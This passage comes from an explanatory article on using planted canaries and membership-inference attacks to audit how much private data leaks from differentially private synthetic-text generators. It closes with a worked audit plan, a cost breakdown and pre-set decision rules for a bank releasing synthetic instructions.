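| Ordinary opening, odd ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.04 |
| Real emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 1.45 |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.61 |
| New, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 0.70 |
| New, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.36 |

Most of the improvement came from the attack rather than the canaries. The third row uses the kind of canary that Meeus and colleagues designed for the older word-pair attack, and the second model found more than nine times as many of them. The comparison slightly disadvantages the word-pair attack, which ran here without their reference generators. Reference generators should strengthen both attacks.

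The values of μ somewhat overstate how well the attacks work. Two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart would let an attacker find 57% of planted canaries at a 1% false positive rate, but the researchers measured 33%, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.9. Their figures are also the highest reached at any point in the second model's training, and a real attacker wouldn't know which point to pick. Because μ is the largest gap over many thresholds, it is almost never zero, so the word-pair attack's values of 0.1 to 0.3 could be mostly chance.

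With three copies of each canary, even the new attack was weak, and the more natural canaries worked best. The researchers didn't run the data audit on single copies.

They also tested whether the second model could complete a canary it had never seen. They gave it the first 50 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next ten, allowing for a few errors. It succeeded more often with planted canaries than with unplanted ones. The test worked best at a temperature of 0.8, where the canaries looked most like real emails.

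Releasing the synthetic emails still leaked much less than releasing the generator. With ten copies of each canary, an attacker who had the generator could perfectly separate planted from unplanted canaries at the higher temperatures. These results come from one collection of emails and one size of synthetic dataset.

### A tiny amount of noise

Mitchell and colleagues also trained a smaller generator, Gemma 3 1B, using DP-SGD with almost no noise. The noise multiplier was about 0.004, compared with 1.11 in Yu and colleagues' stronger setting. After about 1,350 training steps, the formal guarantee was a μ of roughly 9,300, or about 440 under a more realistic assumption about how often each email was used. Since a μ of 7 already allows nearly perfect identification, neither value guarantees meaningful privacy.

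The noise still cut leakage substantially. With one copy of each canary and full access to the generator, every older type of canary had a μ below 1.35. Only some of the new ones, written at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, were above it. The new canaries were again the only ones above 1.35 when the researchers trained the noisy model for longer, until it predicted unseen emails as well as an ordinary model.

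This is a weak reason for a company to add a little noise and skip the formal guarantee. A tester using last year's canaries would have approved a generator that this year's canaries show to be leaking, and next year's canaries may reveal more leakage.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, which no attack can exceed. An audit gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds this often, the true epsilon must be at least so large. Rearranging the earlier limit on membership inference gives

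ε ≥ ln[ (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ]

To allow for chance, the tester uses the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate consistent with the results.

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) reports an audit of one round of private evolution, with a guarantee that covered everything a user contributed. The auditor replaced about 1% of the candidate texts with ones chosen to attract a known user's votes, then tried to tell from the noisy vote counts whether that user had taken part. The theoretical epsilon was 1.695. Attacks with natural text established a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.68, and attacks with random strings established one of 1.11. The true worst case therefore lies between 1.11 and 1.695, and people who write ordinary text are probably less exposed than that, at least to these attacks.

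Aketi and colleagues could simulate a million trials for each case because a trial only adds noise to some counts. The bank can't fine-tune a generator a million times, so it would plant many canaries in a single run and guess which ones it had planted. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that this takes far less compute but can give a looser bound. Because the canaries share one model, their scores aren't independent. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents an auditing toolkit, warns that this undermines a common way of calculating confidence intervals.

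The toolkit also includes a method designed for single runs. If a coin flip decides whether to plant each canary and delta is negligible, an auditor guessing which canaries were planted should do no better than if each guess were right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 95% at 2.91. Suppose the bank guesses only for the 200 canaries with the most extreme scores and gets 150 right. It can then say with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 0.8, which is consistent with a stated epsilon of 2.91 but doesn't confirm it.

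By the standard in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), a lower bound above 2.91 would be evidence that the procedure violates its guarantee. The most likely cause would be a mistake in the code or the privacy accounting.

*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of guesses also limits what an audit can show. Even 200 correct guesses out of 200 would prove only that epsilon is at least about 4.2. Contradicting a claimed epsilon of 5.98 would take nearly 1,200 guesses without a mistake.

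### Why a failed attack doesn't prove safety

The best evidence comes from Mitchell and colleagues' results. A tester who ran only the word-pair attack on the emails with ten-copy canaries would have found almost nothing and might have released the emails.

An audit can also miss leakage because the canaries never reached the generator. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to private training that drops examples that look like outliers. Standard audits then gave a lower bound on leakage near zero, while the provable upper bound stayed the same. Modi and colleagues can't yet say whether the filter improves privacy or current audits miss the leakage. They call the audited figure a "moving target" because it can rise whenever someone invents a better attack. At the bank, a cleaning step that happened to remove odd canaries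 would make the audit look clean even if the merger prompts leaked.

Average leakage scores can obscure the risk to the most exposed people. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) audited real records that appeared only once. For a generator fine-tuned on EU legal documents without differential privacy, the attack identified 50% of unusual records and 12% of randomly chosen ones at a 5% false positive rate, although the overall AUCs for the two groups differed by only 0.07.

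Their results under differential privacy are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues report that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, and that the vulnerable records changed from release to release. But if the scores were pure Gaussian noise, the top tenth would account for about 44% of the sum of the positive scores, and the records in it would also change every time. They also picked the best of 32 attacks in hindsight, with only about 50 members in each test. They conclude that every release needs its own audit, which is sensible regardless of these results because chance affects training.

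### An audit for the bank

The published design inserts 3,000 canaries ten times each, which would add 30,000 prompts to a log of 50,000. A smaller audit could use these groups.

| What the canaries imitate | Written | Planted, on average | Prompts for each | Prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret in one prompt, like the illness | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| A secret in a few prompts, like the merger | 400 | 200 | 6, worded differently | 1,200 |
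| Nothing real: a check that the attack works | 200 | 100 | 10 identical copies | 1,000 |

This adds 2,700 prompts, about 5% of the log. In Mitchell and colleagues' main experiment, canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. The bank doesn't need canaries for the price list, because a secret that appears in 3,000 prompts is likely to reach the synthetic instructions, and the bank can search those for its real prices.

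The canaries should read like requests from the bank's staff, each with an invented illness, deal or customer rather than a made-up drug name. A temperature of about 0.8 to 1 is a reasonable start, because natural canaries worked best with few copies and with small adapters. On Gemma 3 1B with ten copies, the best temperature rose from 0.8 to 1 for the smallest adapter to 2 for one 16 times as large. Very odd canaries, repeated often, also made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting real emails. Someone should check that no canary names a real employee or project.

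The bank should add the canaries to the log before any filtering, so that they go through the same steps as real prompts, and count how many remain after each step. However, it has to add the ten identical copies after removing near-duplicates, because that step would delete most of them. The canaries don't weaken the guarantee for real prompts because they don't depend on the log.

The stated epsilon covers one prompt, so only canaries that each appear in a single prompt can test it. Planting six prompts about one invented merger tests how well the pipeline protects a secret that appears in several prompts, for which the formal guarantee is far weaker.

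Three models then need scoring. Leakage is easiest to detect in the generator, so it is worth testing even if the bank never releases it. If its noise acts like a single release of Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 2.91 at Yu and colleagues' delta corresponds to a μ of about 0.61. A clearly higher μ for single canaries would be a warning.

Testing the second model, which is trained on the exact instructions the bank plans to release, measures what a recipient of the dataset could learn. This is a poor test for leakage of secrets that appear only once. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, a generator with no privacy protection reached a μ of at most 0.7 even when each secret appeared three times, so the test might not distinguish a private generator from an unprotected one when secrets appear once.

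The customized model needs its own audit because most employees will see its answers, not the dataset. Many training programs count only errors in the answer, so training would leave the probability the model assigns to an instruction almost unchanged. The tester should therefore also prompt the model with the openings of canaries, ask direct questions such as which firm the bank is merging with, and compare the results for planted and unplanted secrets. If the customized model reveals more than the dataset audit found, either that audit was too weak or real prompts reached the model some other way.

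The coin-flip comparison from Amin and colleagues is an easy test to add because it needs no canaries and no second model. It also works with groups of unequal size, so the bank can use the employees whose prompts it set aside for quality tests as the held-out group, if it chose them at random. In financial documents from a generator trained at an epsilon of 10, Amin and colleagues found 15 personal details that matched training records and 11 that matched held-out ones, which is no evidence of leakage. For text that a model had rewritten, the same approach showed an epsilon of at least 5.3 on one collection. As with the quality tests, the detailed results should stay inside the bank.

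### What one audit costs

Mitchell and colleagues list the computing time for each stage. The times below are for one audit of a 12-billion-parameter generator, in hours on a single TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune the generator with canaries | 128 |
| Score the canaries with the generator | 5 |
| Generate 100,000 synthetic emails | 800 |
| Fine-tune the second model | 128 |
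| Score the canaries with the second model | 5 |
| Total | About 1,070 |

Generating text takes up three-quarters of the total. But the bank has to fine-tune a generator and produce instructions anyway, so if it plants the canaries in the real run, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, the audit adds only about 140 chip-hours. A separate audit run would keep the canaries out of the final product, but it would require the full amount of compute and test a different model from the one the bank releases.

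The bank also needs a run without privacy protection to check that the attack can find a leak. The bank can use the non-private generator from its quality comparison, as long as it plants canaries there too and keeps everything on the locked server.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A tester who chooses the attack, the threshold and the length of the second model's training after seeing the results can make almost any dataset look safe or unsafe. Aketi and colleagues made these choices on separate data before their final test. The bank can make them on the non-private run, then write down how it will interpret each possible result.

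| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| In the non-private run, the second model finds fewer than 30% of the ten-copy canaries at a 10% false positive rate | The audit is too weak to count. Improve it first. |
| The lower bound for single canaries is above the stated epsilon | Stop and look for an error in the code or the accounting. |
| Planted secrets appear in the instructions or answers more often than unplanted ones | Hold the release and find out how they got through. |
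| The second model finds more than 10% of the merger-like canaries at a 5% false positive rate | Withhold more prompts, or train with a lower epsilon. |
| None of these | Release to the planned audience only. |

If a result is unclear, the tester may want to score more canaries. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks favorable makes errors more likely, but the methods in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) let a tester decide during the audit how many canaries to score while still controlling the error rate.

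The bank should also limit how many times it retrains after a failed audit, perhaps to once, and write new canaries for the second attempt. With enough attempts, a leaky pipeline will pass by luck, and every new generator trained on the same log adds to the total epsilon.
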